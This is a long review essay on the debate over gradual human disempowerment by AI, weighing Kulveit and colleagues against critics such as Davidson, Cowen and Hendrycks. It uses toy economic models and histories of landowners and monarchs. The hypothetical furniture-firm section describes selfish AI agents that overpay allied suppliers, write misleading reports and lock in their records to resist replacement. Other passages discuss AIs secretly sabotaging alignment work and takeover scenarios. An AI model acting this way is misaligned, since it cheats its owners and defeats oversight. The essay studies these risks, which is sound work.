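Davidson's other safeguard, that people copy those who do well, can fail when a habit helps each person but harms the group. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) models this. In the model, people learn a skill by copying the best performer. Most do worse than that performer, by an amount that depends on α, but results vary by an amount β, so a lucky few do better. Using AI for advice reduces both α and β a little, while letting AI do the work reduces both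 a lot.

If N people all copy the same performer, their average result is 0.58β − α compared with that performer, and the best result among them averages β × (ln N + 0.58) − α. In their main comparison, Zhong and colleagues assume that advice cuts α by 20% and β by 5%, while letting AI do the work halves both. With invented starting values of α = 4, β = 1 and N = 100, the results after one round are:

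| Everyone uses AI | Average learner, compared with the old best | New best, compared with the old best |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | −3.4 | +1.2 |
| For advice | −2.7 | +1.7 |
| To do the work | −1.7 | +0.6 |

Anyone who lets AI do the work gets a better result than their neighbours, so the neighbours copy them. But the best performance then improves only about a third as fast as it would if everyone used AI for advice. In Zhong and colleagues' simulation, the population that used AI for advice started behind the one that let AI do the work, and overtook it after 18 generations. Using AI for advice could prevail in the long run only if groups competed and people learned mostly from their own group. AI makes this less likely if it helps culture cross borders. The harm in this model is slower progress, which is much milder than disempowerment, and it depends on how much AI reduces variety.

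Some variants might also spread because they are comforting. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit predicts that ideologies presenting humanity's replacement by AI as desirable, heroic or inevitable will succeed because they relieve the distress of thinking about the risk. Such a belief could spread among people without any help from AI. It would matter most if it were held by the officials or executives deciding how much control to hand over to AI.

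### Tobacco, redistribution and shared incentives

If one system drifts, another may correct it. The state can redistribute money, voters can replace the government, and public opinion can shame a company. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these corrections would be reliable, partly because influence between systems can work against people as easily as for them.

Tobacco is one of their examples. States have taxed and restricted cigarettes to protect people, but tobacco companies spent some of their profits disputing the science and resisting the rules. The outcome is more encouraging than the example suggests, since the share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42% in 1965 to about 12% in 2022. But the decline took more than half a century, and human doctors, voters and officials brought it about.

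Sahoo describes a possible feedback loop in which a distorted culture produces bad politics, bad politics produces weak regulation, and weak regulation speeds up the adoption of AI, which distorts culture further. Whether the effect grows depends on how much of a change each of the four links passes on. If each passes on half, only about 6% of the original change returns to culture, and the effect dies out. If each amplifies the change by 10%, it returns about 46% larger and keeps growing. Nobody has measured these links, so the loop is only a possibility for now.

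Even a successful correction can shift the burden from one system to another. Redistribution would replace lost wages, but people would then depend more on the state while the state depended less on them. Suppose a household earns 40 and receives 10 from the state. Halving the state's payments would cut the household's income by a tenth. If AI eliminated the wages and the state paid 60 instead, the household would be better off, but halving the payments would cut its income by half.

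Alaska offers a small example. The state pays every eligible resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money, and in 2016 the governor cut it by about half. Voters then elected a governor who had promised to restore the full amount, but later payments still fell short of the old formula. Alaskans also had jobs, so they could get by on a smaller dividend. Giving people shares in companies instead of payments would reduce their dependence on yearly budgets, but they would still need the state to enforce their ownership.

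Finally, every system faces the same incentives. A ministry, a newspaper and a court all have reasons to use AI that is cheaper and faster than their staff, just as a haulage firm does. If three safeguards each had a 10% chance of failing, the chance of losing all three would be 0.1% if they failed independently, but 10% if a single cause disabled them all together.

Real institutions lie between these extremes because they adopt technology at different speeds, and not always to save money. Many countries require human judges, and some require human juries, regardless of what an alternative would cost. Such rules could keep the courts dependent on people after much of the economy had stopped relying on human work, but only while legislators kept the rules in place.

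## The reply that owners, voters and obedient AIs would keep people in charge

People could hold on to institutions besides the courts. Even in an economy with no human workers, people would still vote, own the machines and tell them what to do. If the machines obeyed, it is hard to see who would take control away from everyone.

Davidson makes this argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes from a couple of days with the 2025 paper. He accepts that competition can push people to hand over control even if no AI seeks power, and that most people might lose their influence this way. But he thinks the most convincing versions of the story rely on one of two more familiar dangers. Either the AIs are misaligned, so they don't serve the people they are supposed to serve, or a few people end up with nearly all the power. He can imagine everyone losing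 control after engineers have solved alignment, but guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as either danger.

Kulveit and others replied under the post, and the exchange dealt with the economy, culture and the state separately.

### Living off the machines

Davidson agrees that people would stop earning wages. But by default, people would still own the companies, land and computers. If nobody pays the AIs, the owners would get all the income from the AIs' work, and obedient AIs could invest it for them.

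Even if the law let AIs earn and keep money, Davidson expects competition between them to push their pay down, much as Thomas Malthus thought population growth would keep human wages low. If a copy costs 50 cents an hour to run and earns $5, it is worth running more copies, and pay falls towards 50 cents. An AI that spends everything it earns on its own computing has nothing left to invest. If some AIs grew rich anyway, governments could tax them.

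A defender of the paper replied that competition holds down companies' profits too, yet some companies still earn more than they spend, reinvest the difference and come to dominate their markets. Davidson granted that AIs' pay might settle a little above their running costs. He was more interested in the suggestion that AIs could make business spending hard to distinguish from consumption. For example, a company's AI might keep ordering chips that no customer needs and record them as an investment. The AI would have no wage or other income to tax, but it would still decide how the resources were used.

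In his reply, Kulveit sums up the sceptical case as "everyone owns index funds" and "state taxes AIs". An index fund holds shares in every company on a list, such as the roughly 500 largest in the United States. He doubts that such funds would capture the growth of an economy in upheaval, because much of that growth would come from companies not yet on the list. He adds that share ownership and taxes both depend on the state, so people would rely on it more heavily.

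A defender of the paper said, as an example, that most people in the United States and Canada then had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Even if such a company later sells shares to the public, only its existing owners benefit from its growth before then. But rules that keep ordinary people out would presumably keep AIs out too. Davidson concluded that these rules favour a small group of well-connected human investors, and so concentrate power rather than disempower humanity.

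Davidson also asked why the state would matter more than it does now, since property has always depended on it. The reply, which seems right, was that a worker who loses her savings can keep earning, but a pensioner who loses his pension may go hungry.

### What happened to the landowners

Kulveit relies on an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge to show how difficult it would be to own a share of everything. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Millidge (2024) compares people who live off AI to the landed aristocracies that dominated most societies before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics just as industry began to need huge investments. They seemed best placed to profit, but within 100 to 200 years they had become a minor force at best.

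Millidge starts with a change in what counted as capital. Wealth had meant farmland, but the best returns now came from factories, mines and railways, which newcomers mostly founded and then expanded out of profits. Landowners could not easily buy a share of every new firm, just as investors today can't buy into every start-up. They also struggled to charge newcomers the full value of what they supplied. A landlord knew what a wheat field would yield and could set the rent to take nearly all the surplus, but he had little idea what the same field was worth to someone planning a cotton mill, so the mill owner kept the difference. Even landowners who did invest had limited control, because managers knew far more about the business than shareholders did. Millidge expects this gap in knowledge to be much wider when the managers are AIs.

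He calls it "essentially mathematically impossible" for the original owners to keep their share of a growing economy unless they capture all the new value. How fast they lose it depends on how much leaks to newcomers. Suppose that people own everything at first, and that a fraction L of each gain on their capital goes to AIs. Each time the economy doubles, people's share is multiplied by 1 − L/2. After ten doublings, when the economy is 1,024 times its original size:

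| Share of each gain that leaks to AIs | People's share of all capital | People's wealth, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 974 times |
| 10% | 60% | 613 times |
| 50% | 6% | 58 times |

With a leak of 1%, people would still own half of everything after 138 doublings. No economy could double that often on a finite planet, so a small leak is harmless in practice. Millidge thinks incumbents have usually captured less than half of new value, which would put people near the bottom row. Even there, they would be vastly richer than before, and he agrees that living standards would probably rise while people's relative power collapsed.

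But the comparison with landowners is incomplete, because the value they lost went to people who were working for themselves. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the essay, *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, pointed out that strongly aligned AIs would not do this. It would be as if an aristocrat who owned a tenth of the country's capital had also commanded a tenth of its industrialists and workers, all devoted to making him richer. Value would pass to AIs only if some of them acted for themselves, and Millidge says there is relatively little economic incentive to build such AIs. He expects them to arise through mistakes, malice or a gradual increase in autonomy.

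Other readers disputed the history. One wrote that the heirs of Europe's nobility are still very rich on average, and another replied that this counts only the families that survived revolution, conquest and land reform. England, which Millidge does not discuss, is close to the most favorable case for the owners, because its landed families faced no revolution in the industrial period. Some, such as the Grosvenors, who own much of Mayfair and Belgravia in London, remained extremely rich. But in 1911 the House of Lords, where many great landowners sat, lost its power to veto most laws. So English landowners suffered at most relative disempowerment, and they were displaced by voters, workers and manufacturers whom the country needed.

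Even if people as a whole kept their capital, most individuals might own very little of it. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, discusses the argument that large funds earn higher returns because they can hire better managers and reach a wider range of investments, so capital increasingly goes to heirs. He also explains why concentrated ownership matters less today than it might later. Two firms grow 60–80% of America's carrots, which hardly affects inequality because carrots account for so little of the country's income. Capital accounts for much more, but wages still make up most of income. If machines did all the work, nearly everyone's income would depend on what they owned or what the state gave them. Davidson's economic argument is therefore a much better reason to expect humanity as a whole to keep its share than to expect most individuals to keep theirs.

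### Who decides what people want?

Davidson argued that people with money would decide which culture to pay for. Kulveit objects that this treats people's preferences as fixed, as economists usually do, even though culture largely produces those preferences. He points to anonymous social media accounts run from India and Pakistan, whose owners have almost no economic power but influence right-wing debate in the United States. He thinks they even affect the opinions of Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer.

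Davidson replied that AIs producing culture would have human owners, who could tell them what to make. But obedience would not prevent clickbait. A defender of the paper imagined people owning shares in a company that fills social media with AI accounts and competes to make the most irresistible posts. The shareholders might dislike those posts as much as anyone else does.

A reader of the exchange gave a better reason for hope. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, who attacked much of what it stood for, because no defender of the aristocracy was nearly as witty. With AI, wit would no longer be scarce. Even if groups favourable to people paid for only 1% of all content, that 1% might be as entertaining as the rest, and people could choose what appealed to them more. They could choose it only if it reached them, so much would depend on who controlled the recommendation algorithms.

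### The king's tax collectors

Davidson accepts that governments might neglect citizens whose work they no longer needed, but he argues that people would still run those governments. He says only dozens of people control the leading states and AI companies, including Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI laboratories. They could ask honest, extremely capable AIs whether they were about to lose control. He can't see why all of them would compete so fiercely, or drift so far, that they lost power anyway.

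Kulveit doubts that formal power would remain real power. English kings once had a large say in customs duties and could spend the revenue. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king no longer sets them or decides how to spend the money. AIs might similarly collect income in the name of people who had little say over it.

This example persuaded at least one reader of the opposite. English kings knew they were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war against Parliament and was executed in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688. Later monarchs gave up most of what remained knowing what could happen to kings who refused. The closest parallel would be AIs seizing some countries by force and the rest surrendering, which is much nearer to the old story of sudden takeover. The monarchy does show that a title can long outlast the power that came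 with it, but it doesn't show that people would lose that power without resisting.

Kulveit also thinks Davidson overestimates how freely leaders act today. The head of a large company or state often serves the organisation more than it serves them, and may lose their job if they put other aims first. This is true of many chief executives, but a board that dismisses one usually appoints another human, and human shareholders elect the board. Kulveit's point explains why no single leader can do as they please, but not yet how leaders, boards and shareholders could all lose control.

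One of his co-authors suggested that a ruler might knowingly accept a century of wealth and power in return for letting an AI do as it pleased with his domain afterwards. If enough rivals took such deals, anyone who refused might fall too far behind to have any say in the long run. Leaders who would all gain from stopping might also fail to agree on how to divide the gains. Davidson answered that this still assumes a misaligned AI, because an aligned one would go on representing the ruler's interests after he had handed over control.

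### Aligned to whom?

By this stage, much of the disagreement was about what "aligned" means. Kulveit proposed calling an AI aligned if it does what its developer wants and approves of, and settles conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't terribly bad. He thinks people could still gradually lose control to AIs that met this modest standard. He agrees that they wouldn't if "aligned" meant something far more ambitious, such as doing what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

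Davidson accepted the modest standard and still disagreed, so the dispute isn't only about definitions. If AIs met that standard, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AIs that seek power.

The modest standard also doesn't specify whom the AI serves. Kulveit considers an AI that works for the American government. If it is loyal to the government as an institution, people might approve decisions that no human really makes. If it is loyal to the president personally, the country has moved a long way from a republic towards a dictatorship, and he expects officials and citizens to fight that. Davidson would prefer everyone to have an AI that represents their own political interests. Such an AI could meet the standard too, but someone would have to build it, and governments and large companies have more money to spend on AIs that serve themselves.

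A sceptic in another discussion of the paper said that people would simply ask a wise AI whether they were losing control, and change course if it said yes. A defender jokingly imagined the AI politely confirming the problem and explaining that the solution is a massive reform of the government. The AI then says it can't help to destabilise the government, because that would be illegal, and offers advice on mental health instead. An AI can be honest and obey every rule while leaving its user no better able to act. But much reform is legal in a democracy, and an honest warning to millions of voters would have some value.

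Davidson then tried to build the strongest version of the 2025 argument himself. In his scenario, about twenty companies in several rival power blocs sell AIs that don't seek power but serve people badly. Anyone who wants to compete has to use them, even though they return less than 1% of the value to the user and spend the rest on their own aims. People adopt beliefs that excuse this, and prefer AIs that flatter them to ones that warn them. He found the scenario more convincing than he had expected.

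He still suspects that half-aligned AIs would not stay that way for long. If they were willing to help, companies could set millions of them to work on aligning the next generation properly. If they secretly sabotaged the work, the danger would be the familiar one of AIs seeking power. He also allows that alignment might get harder as AIs take on more complicated work and people stop paying for the research. Kulveit and colleagues' argument would matter most in that case.

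### Moving the problem from cup to cup

In a post about such conversations, Kulveit complained that they often turn into a shell game, with people answering each worry by pointing to a different system. When they hear that AI could remove their economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute the money. When they hear that the state might stop caring, they say that culture and democratic institutions will restrain it. When they hear that culture might drift too, they suggest that there may be an economic solution. Each answer is reasonable, but it relies on a system that would also weaken as people became less useful.

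The complaint is fair against anyone who expects each system to fix the problems of the next, but less so against Davidson, whose main safeguard in all three is AIs that do what their owners want. He also turned the argument around, suggesting that if the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another, and all three serve people fairly well now, they might help one another keep doing so.

Both outcomes are possible when systems depend on each other. Which one follows depends on whether ownership and obedient AIs would have a stronger effect than the falling need for people. Kulveit also suggests that laboratories and researchers avoid the argument because it doesn't fit their careers or plans. That may explain why they neglect the argument, but it isn't a reason to believe it.

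### "Checks and balances forever"

Tyler Cowen, who had asked Hendrycks for a formal model, was more dismissive than Davidson. In *Gradual Empowerment?*, a February 2025 post on Marginal Revolution, he called the paper one of the smarter arguments he had seen but said he was "very far from convinced". He asked when humans had ever been in control. He noted that people were already cloning the Chinese model DeepSeek for very small sums, and asked why the future should not be decentralised, with plenty of human ownership.

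His main argument is that, long before AI, a lone individual had almost no bargaining power against a society united against him. Yet societies rarely unite to crush anyone except extreme criminals, because there isn't enough collusion. He saw no real argument in the paper that AIs would collude against people. American and Chinese AIs seem unlikely to cooperate much with each other, so he expects "checks and balances forever".

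Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that the paper never claimed AIs would collude. He was in "violent agreement" with the paper and thought its case was even stronger than presented. In his view, people would have to collude to keep control, by agreeing not to hand it over, while competition rewarded whoever broke the agreement. Monkeys survive where enough people want them to, not because people compete with each other, and he doubted that competition between AIs would protect us any better.

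He is right about what the paper says. Cowen's lone individual is also protected because societies need most of their members to turn up for work and not rebel, a point Mowshowitz emphasises. Mowshowitz thinks this power to rebel matters more than the link between taxes and representation, and that the paper says too little about it. But Cowen's question about ownership is a good one, and it doesn't depend on collusion. If millions of people own AIs that obey them, it isn't clear why people would lose power.

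Mowshowitz answers by adding a seventh claim to the paper's six. He expects owners to set their AIs free, because an AI that can pursue a goal without waiting for a person will beat one that can't. A company that approves each decision would lose to one that tells its AI to make money and leaves it alone. Eventually the owner might own the AI only in name. His reply depends heavily on this claim, which is hard to reconcile with Millidge's view that there is little economic incentive to make AIs independent. An investor who leaves every decision to a fund manager can still withdraw her money, and companies would similarly have reason to pay for AIs that work alone but return the profits and stop when told to.

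### Would people put up with it?

Everyone in these exchanges says little about people who fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August, Jedlička (2026) of the Czech Academy of Sciences criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh mainly for this omission. He welcomes their attention to society but argues that they treat people as onlookers. In their scenarios, he writes, feedback only makes things worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

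He thinks history makes this unlikely. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. He points out that the workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He also doubts that people everywhere would lose influence in the same way, because the European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's Communist Party controls companies more tightly.

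People could start resisting before the technology exists, because they act on what they expect. For example, depositors who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which expectations about advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development. A widely believed warning about disempowerment might therefore help prevent it.

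He overstates his case a little, since Kulveit and colleagues consider redistribution, elections and regulation as corrections and explain why these could fail. He also admits that a revolt might fail and strengthen the existing order. The Luddites are not an encouraging example, because Parliament made breaking the machines punishable by death and the machines stayed in use. But his criticism does show that the 2025 argument holds only if resistance doesn't stop the series of small losses before it becomes a catastrophe.

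The paper's feedback loops can provide that step, on one condition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every point of influence people lose causes them to lose another 1.2 points in the next round, for instance because AI companies grow richer and lobby harder. Resistance wins back half a point of that while people still have all their influence, and proportionally less as their influence falls. If h is the share of influence they have left, each point lost leads to

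1.2 − 0.5 × h

further points lost in the next round. If people lose five points at the start, each round of losses is smaller than the last, and the process stops with about 79% of their influence left. If they lose ten points at the start, their influence eventually falls below 40%. From then on each round is larger than the one before, and they end with nothing. No single event causes the collapse, and nobody would notice anything special about the round in which it became unavoidable.

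The difference arises because resistance weakens as people lose influence. The paper gives a reason to expect this, since strikes and boycotts work only against someone who needs the strikers or their money. So the loops do supply a mechanism, but whether it would lead to catastrophe depends on how strong they are. If each point lost caused only 1.0 further points before resistance, the decline after the same ten-point loss would stop with people keeping about 77% of their influence. Jedlička's examples suggest that resistance would start early, while it was still strong.

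*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a more specific mechanism inside governments. Officials already tend to spend their time on issues that attract attention instead of issues that matter. When AI systems allocate resources the same way, human deliberation looks like an expensive delay, and institutions remove it to save money. The loss then becomes permanent because nobody can effectively contest the decisions. This is a plausible reason for removing people, but it also needs an explanation of what would stop a government from rehiring its human reviewers after a scandal.

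People could also lose influence permanently without dying out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone predicting extinction has to show why intervention, adaptation and survival would all fail when people live across the world in very different conditions. It accepts that disempowerment could come from accumulated dependence rather than one decisive incident. The feedback loops could explain how people became powerless. Mowshowitz thinks people would be unlikely to survive long afterwards, but that depends on a separate argument that machines would compete with them for land and energy and that nobody would set any aside for people.

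### What they still disagree about

It is an open question how far a group would fall behind its competitors by keeping people in charge. In another online exchange, a defender of the paper described two teams of people and AIs. Both tell their AI to become as powerful as possible, but the second adds that the people must stay in charge. The defender argued that if the more powerful team always wins, the first team survives and its people lose control. A critic replied that the second team's AI could use every strategy the first one used and still let people decide at the end what to do with the proceeds. The critic expected the second team to be delayed once, perhaps by a month, while it made its AI trustworthy. The defenders expect that keeping people in charge would continue to slow it down.

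Slower growth puts a company much further behind than a one-time delay. Suppose that two equal companies each grow by 20% a year. If one loses a month at the start, its share of their combined size falls permanently to about 49.6%. If human oversight instead reduces its growth to 15% a year, its share falls to 30% after 20 years and 11% after 50. A law requiring the same oversight of both companies would remove this disadvantage between them, but a country with such a law would still be at a disadvantage to rivals without one.

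They also disagree about whether the problem can wait. Davidson argues that people will understand gradual disempowerment much better once it has begun, and will have powerful AIs to help them respond. A coup or a sudden takeover may not be obvious until it is too late to act, so he would work on those first. Mowshowitz likes the idea of asking aligned AIs for a solution, but warns that some steps can't be undone, such as releasing extremely capable models for anyone to copy. Kulveit doubts that the AIs people consulted would be working for them, because he expects that weaker AIs would already have changed the companies and governments that built the stronger ones.

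Davidson and one of the co-authors also disagreed about how likely the danger has to be before it deserves attention. Davidson had judged it less plausible than AI takeovers and coups. The co-author objected that this standard was too strict, because a risk can be worth studying without being the largest, and Davidson reworded his summary more carefully.

Finally, some of the sceptics don't think giving up control would be so bad. Davidson points out that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to aligned AIs that would decide better. A reader of *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* went further, arguing that people might come to accept AIs as their successors, much as parents accept that their children will inherit the world. Another reader responded by asking if he could have all of the first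 reader's possessions.

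## What the 2025 account kept, gained and lost

Hendrycks disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues about whether AIs have to be selfish for people to lose control, but part of the disagreement is only about words. Hendrycks's broad definition of selfishness covers even ordinary automation, so it would also cover the obedient AIs in the 2025 paper. The rest is about the role of agents that spread by deceiving people, gathering power or evading rules. Hendrycks expects such agents to win, while Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control without them.

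### One firm, two kinds of agent

Suppose a furniture maker has 300 employees, most of whom live in the same town, and spends $10 million a year on timber. It then hands its purchasing and hiring over to AI agents.

If the agents are selfish, the trouble starts inside the firm. The purchasing agent favours suppliers that run the same model and overpays them by 2%, which costs the firm about $200,000 a year. No manager notices, because the agent also writes the reports. The hiring agent recommends another copy of itself whenever someone resigns. Both agents store their records in a form that other software can't read, so replacing them would take months. The agents need not intend any of this, because those with these habits stay in use longer than others, and rival firms copy what seems to be working.

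If the agents are obedient, every report is accurate. The purchasing agent buys the cheapest reliable timber, as its managers asked. An automated sawmill offers a load for $4,000. A mill where a clerk answers enquiries would charge $40 less, but the clerk replies the next day, and the delay would cost the factory $50. The agent orders from the automated mill and explains why. After losing enough orders, the other mill automates its sales office or closes. The hiring agent recommends hiring a person whenever that is cheaper, which happens less often each year, and after ten years the firm has 20 employees. It stops paying for the carpentry course at the local college. When the town proposes a tax on automated factories, the firm's lawyers oppose it. Hardly anyone in the town still works at the firm, so few people could strike.

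An inspector who examined each agent separately could find fault only with the selfish pair. Those two harm the owner, who pays for overpriced timber. The obedient agents give her exactly what she asked for, and the losses fall on the clerk, the carpenters and the town. So people can lose influence over a firm without any AI being selfish in the narrower sense. With the obedient agents, though, the owner keeps her influence, which is why Davidson's objection about ownership is harder to answer when defending the 2025 argument.

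She could also tell the obedient agent to keep buying from the slower mill, which would cost her $10 a load, or 0.25 per cent. The 2025 argument depends heavily on whether many small choices like this one would put her at a disadvantage against competitors.

| | Hendrycks | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What competes | Mainly AI agents and their designs | Mainly firms, states and cultural variants |
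| What spreads | Traits that keep an agent in use, including harmful ones | Practices that need fewer people |
| How the AIs behave | Selfishly, with or without intent | Possibly just as their users ask |
| What protects people now | They choose which AIs to copy | Institutions need them |
| How the protection fails | Competition and deception distort the choice | AI supplies what people used to supply |
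| Who loses first in the furniture firm | The owner | Workers, suppliers and the town |

### Selection among firms

Kulveit and colleagues dropped the claim that competition favours selfish AIs but kept the idea of selection. They expect decision-makers who resist the pressure to replace people to lose out eventually to those who don't. Hendrycks made much the same prediction in 2023, writing that companies and countries that resisted would "simply be outcompeted". Both predictions are about selection among firms and states, whereas most of Hendrycks's paper is about selection among AIs.

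The Price equation applies at either level. For firms, let z be the share of decisions that people make, and let w be the factor by which a firm's sales grow in a year. The first term measures how much market share firms that rely on people lose to the others, and the second measures how much firms change their own share of decisions made by people.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that cautious and hasty firms each make half of an industry's sales. People make 90% of the decisions in cautious firms, which grow by 5% a year, and 50% in hasty firms, which grow by 15%. Weighted by sales, people make 70% of the decisions at first. The covariance between people's share of decisions and the firms' growth factors is −0.01, and the average growth factor is 1.10, so selection alone lowers people's share by 0.9 percentage points in the first year. If every firm also hands another 5% of its decisions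 to AI that year, people's share falls by 5.9 points in all. Most of the loss in this example comes from managers in surviving firms changing their minds. If no firm changed its practice, the cautious firms would still have 29% of sales after ten years.

Selection among firms can also work against selection among agents. The selfish purchasing agent costs its firm $200,000 a year, so a rival with an honest agent could charge less and take its customers. Hendrycks describes a similar conflict in ordinary companies, where departments make their colleagues depend on them and sometimes damage the business. The selfish agent could still win if it spread to many firms before the first one went bankrupt.

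When an agent's misconduct hurts only outsiders, as undetected lawbreaking often does, selection at both levels favours the agent. Competition between firms also doesn't protect against the 2025 scenario, in which the agents that displace people are the ones that serve their owners best.

### What Hendrycks had already said

Much of the 2025 argument appears in Hendrycks's paper, but mostly in the sections on counterarguments and remedies, which he tells readers they can skip. In them he warns that very helpful AIs could enfeeble people, like the characters in the film *WALL-E*, who are too weak to walk and live in the care of machines. AIs could make the world more complicated while people became less capable. Or life could speed up until people had to delegate more and more important decisions to keep up. People might then lose control "even though AIs would only be doing what we told them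 to do". This scenario is very close to the obedient version of the furniture firm.

He also develops his point that steering each AI does not steer the system. Goals can conflict, as when one part of the US government campaigned to sell more cheese while another urged people to eat less saturated fat. People can also collectively defeat a goal they share. The economist Thomas Schelling showed that a town can become highly segregated even if all its residents want some diversity, because each moves for small reasons of their own.

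Hendrycks applies this to war, using an example that doesn't require a selfish AI. Suppose leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their weapons if they give AIs more autonomy, but are certain to lose the war if they don't. If autonomy would prevent defeat, it is the better bet unless losing control would be more than ten times as bad as losing the war. Leaders often see defeat as the end of their nation, so they might take the risk even though the other side faces the same choice and both sides would prefer that neither took it.

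In his conclusion, Hendrycks warns that as people become less necessary for each task, "eventually nothing will really depend on us". He says that technology and government, unlike the evolution of AIs, cannot go on without people, and an appendix says political parties can't exist without them either. Kulveit and colleagues go further and think a government could also continue after it stopped needing its citizens.

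Kulveit and colleagues also give dependence a different role. Hendrycks treats people's uselessness mainly as a result of competition between people and AIs, and as a reason for AIs not to cooperate with people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states have served people in large part because people were needed. That claim and their detail about taxes, armies and culture are the main addition. Their one sentence about Hendrycks covers only his prediction that evolution will favour selfish species, probably including AIs, and may lead to human extinction. It leaves out what he says about enfeeblement and collective outcomes.

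Hendrycks soon put more weight on dependence on AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which he wrote with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, came out two months after *Gradual Disempowerment*. Its section on the "erosion of control" describes how firms that let AI set the pace need still more AI to keep up. Eventually nobody can remove AI from essential infrastructure and markets without risking collapse. AI gains power over armies in the same way, without seizing it, because an army that gave up AI would be weaker than its rivals.

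### Earlier accounts of the whole system

Concern about institutions is older than either paper, although the papers' dates suggest that researchers worried about selfish agents first. Kulveit and colleagues trace the concern about institutions to a list of existential risks that Nick Bostrom published in 2002. In one of these, humanity's potential or core values are "eroded by evolutionary development". Bostrom thought this might take a long time, but that choices made soon could determine whether it happened. In 2014 he used the phrase "Disneyland with no children" for a civilisation that keeps growing after competition has eliminated consciousness.

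Scott Alexander applied the idea to companies in a 2016 blog post, *Ascended Economy?*. He describes a firm that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers support families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customers drive their children to football. The firm replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, and each change raises its profits. Then an automated fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials between other automated firms. If this happened everywhere, the economy might grow for centuries without benefiting anyone.

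Alexander raised good objections to his own story. The first companies have to sell to people, and later ones to those companies, so every company should ultimately serve people. A robot maker and a steel mine could trade only with each other forever, but nobody would have a reason to set this up, so it would have to happen by accident. People should also remain the "stockholders of last resort", since they paid for the first companies.

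He saw one way round this. There might be a hundred layers of companies between a mine and a human customer, each serving the next slightly imperfectly. If each layer kept 99% of what the customer wanted, 37% would be left after a hundred layers, compared with 90% if each kept 99.9%. The danger therefore depends on the length of the chain and the size of the errors, and customers would have some reason to complain about large errors. Alexander did not expect this future, because he thought superintelligence would probably emerge from a laboratory before an economy could form around it.

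Christiano's 2019 story of institutions that pursue whatever they can measure belongs to the same tradition. Two years later, Andrew Critch named the general pattern in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A robust agent-agnostic process has an outcome that doesn't depend much on which agents carry out which parts of it. He gives wars and economies as examples. In the furniture case, even if the owner bought her purchasing agent from a different company, the mill with the human clerk would still lose the order.

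The closest forerunner, Critch and Russell's *TASRA* (2023), appeared three months after Hendrycks's paper. It tells a story about a "production web". Software that advises managers gradually takes over their jobs, and another version learns to improve the software. Companies that insist on keeping people fall behind. Living standards rise in almost every country, and many workers leave with generous payments. Automated firms in mining, construction, freight and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with each other because they can close deals faster. Eventually they need nothing from firms outside the web, so they have no commercial reason to look after people. By the time everyone realises this, people depend on the web for food and water and can't safely stop it. *TASRA* compares people to ants that have lost the ability to digest anything except food from one kind of tree, and so have to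 defend it.

This story falls between the other two. As in the 2025 paper, competition drives the change and no single actor is responsible. But the companies are not fully obedient, because they learn their goals by imitating business leaders and end up pursuing a vague mixture of profit, size and status. An automated chief executive loyal to its shareholders would presumably warn the board and keep paying dividends. Even so, it might act without the board's approval if the board had reluctantly ordered it to stop asking, because rivals that skipped this step were faster.

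### What the new account gained

Kulveit and colleagues' most important gain is that they don't need to predict what AIs will want. Their argument instead relies on assumptions about people, such as that owners will keep choosing the cheaper option and that officials will let them. This is an improvement, because historians and economists know far more about how people behave than anyone knows about the motives of future AIs. It also has a drawback, since obedient AIs would stop if enough of their owners told them to.

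The argument also holds against Boudry and Friederich's objection that people breed AIs and can breed docile ones, because docile AIs are just what a firm would want in place of its staff. But the same objection can be applied to firms. People write company law, grant licences and break up monopolies, so one could say that they have partly domesticated firms too. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that firms also influence the people who regulate them. They cite Leggett's point that American companies have a legal right to fund political activity. How far firms already escape control in this way is a political question that better AI training would not settle.

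A third gain is a connection to economics and political science. Kulveit and colleagues draw on Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their people for money and soldiers, and on Margaret Levi, who showed that tax collection depends on most people's willingness to pay. They say that the rulers of South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in education, and that this helped bring about democracy two generations later. Such cases let people test the argument against history instead of waiting for advanced AI. They also expose it to counterexamples such as the Soviet Union, which educated its people too but remained a dictatorship for about seventy years.

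Jedlička thinks the paper uses these fields only superficially. He complains that it treats society as a set of interacting systems, which is one approach among many in sociology. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's view that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Kulveit and colleagues could accept this and add that competition puts pressure on people to go through. They cite research by MacInnes and others on competition between states, in which "what is effective becomes mandatory" whether or not it is good for people. The disagreement is about how strong this pressure is, and historical cases can help to settle it.

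Finally, the 2025 paper proposes things to measure. They include:

- AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital
- the fraction of major company decisions that AIs make
- the amount AIs spend without supervision
- the share of widely read or watched material that people create
- the complexity of new laws, as a rough sign of whether people can understand them

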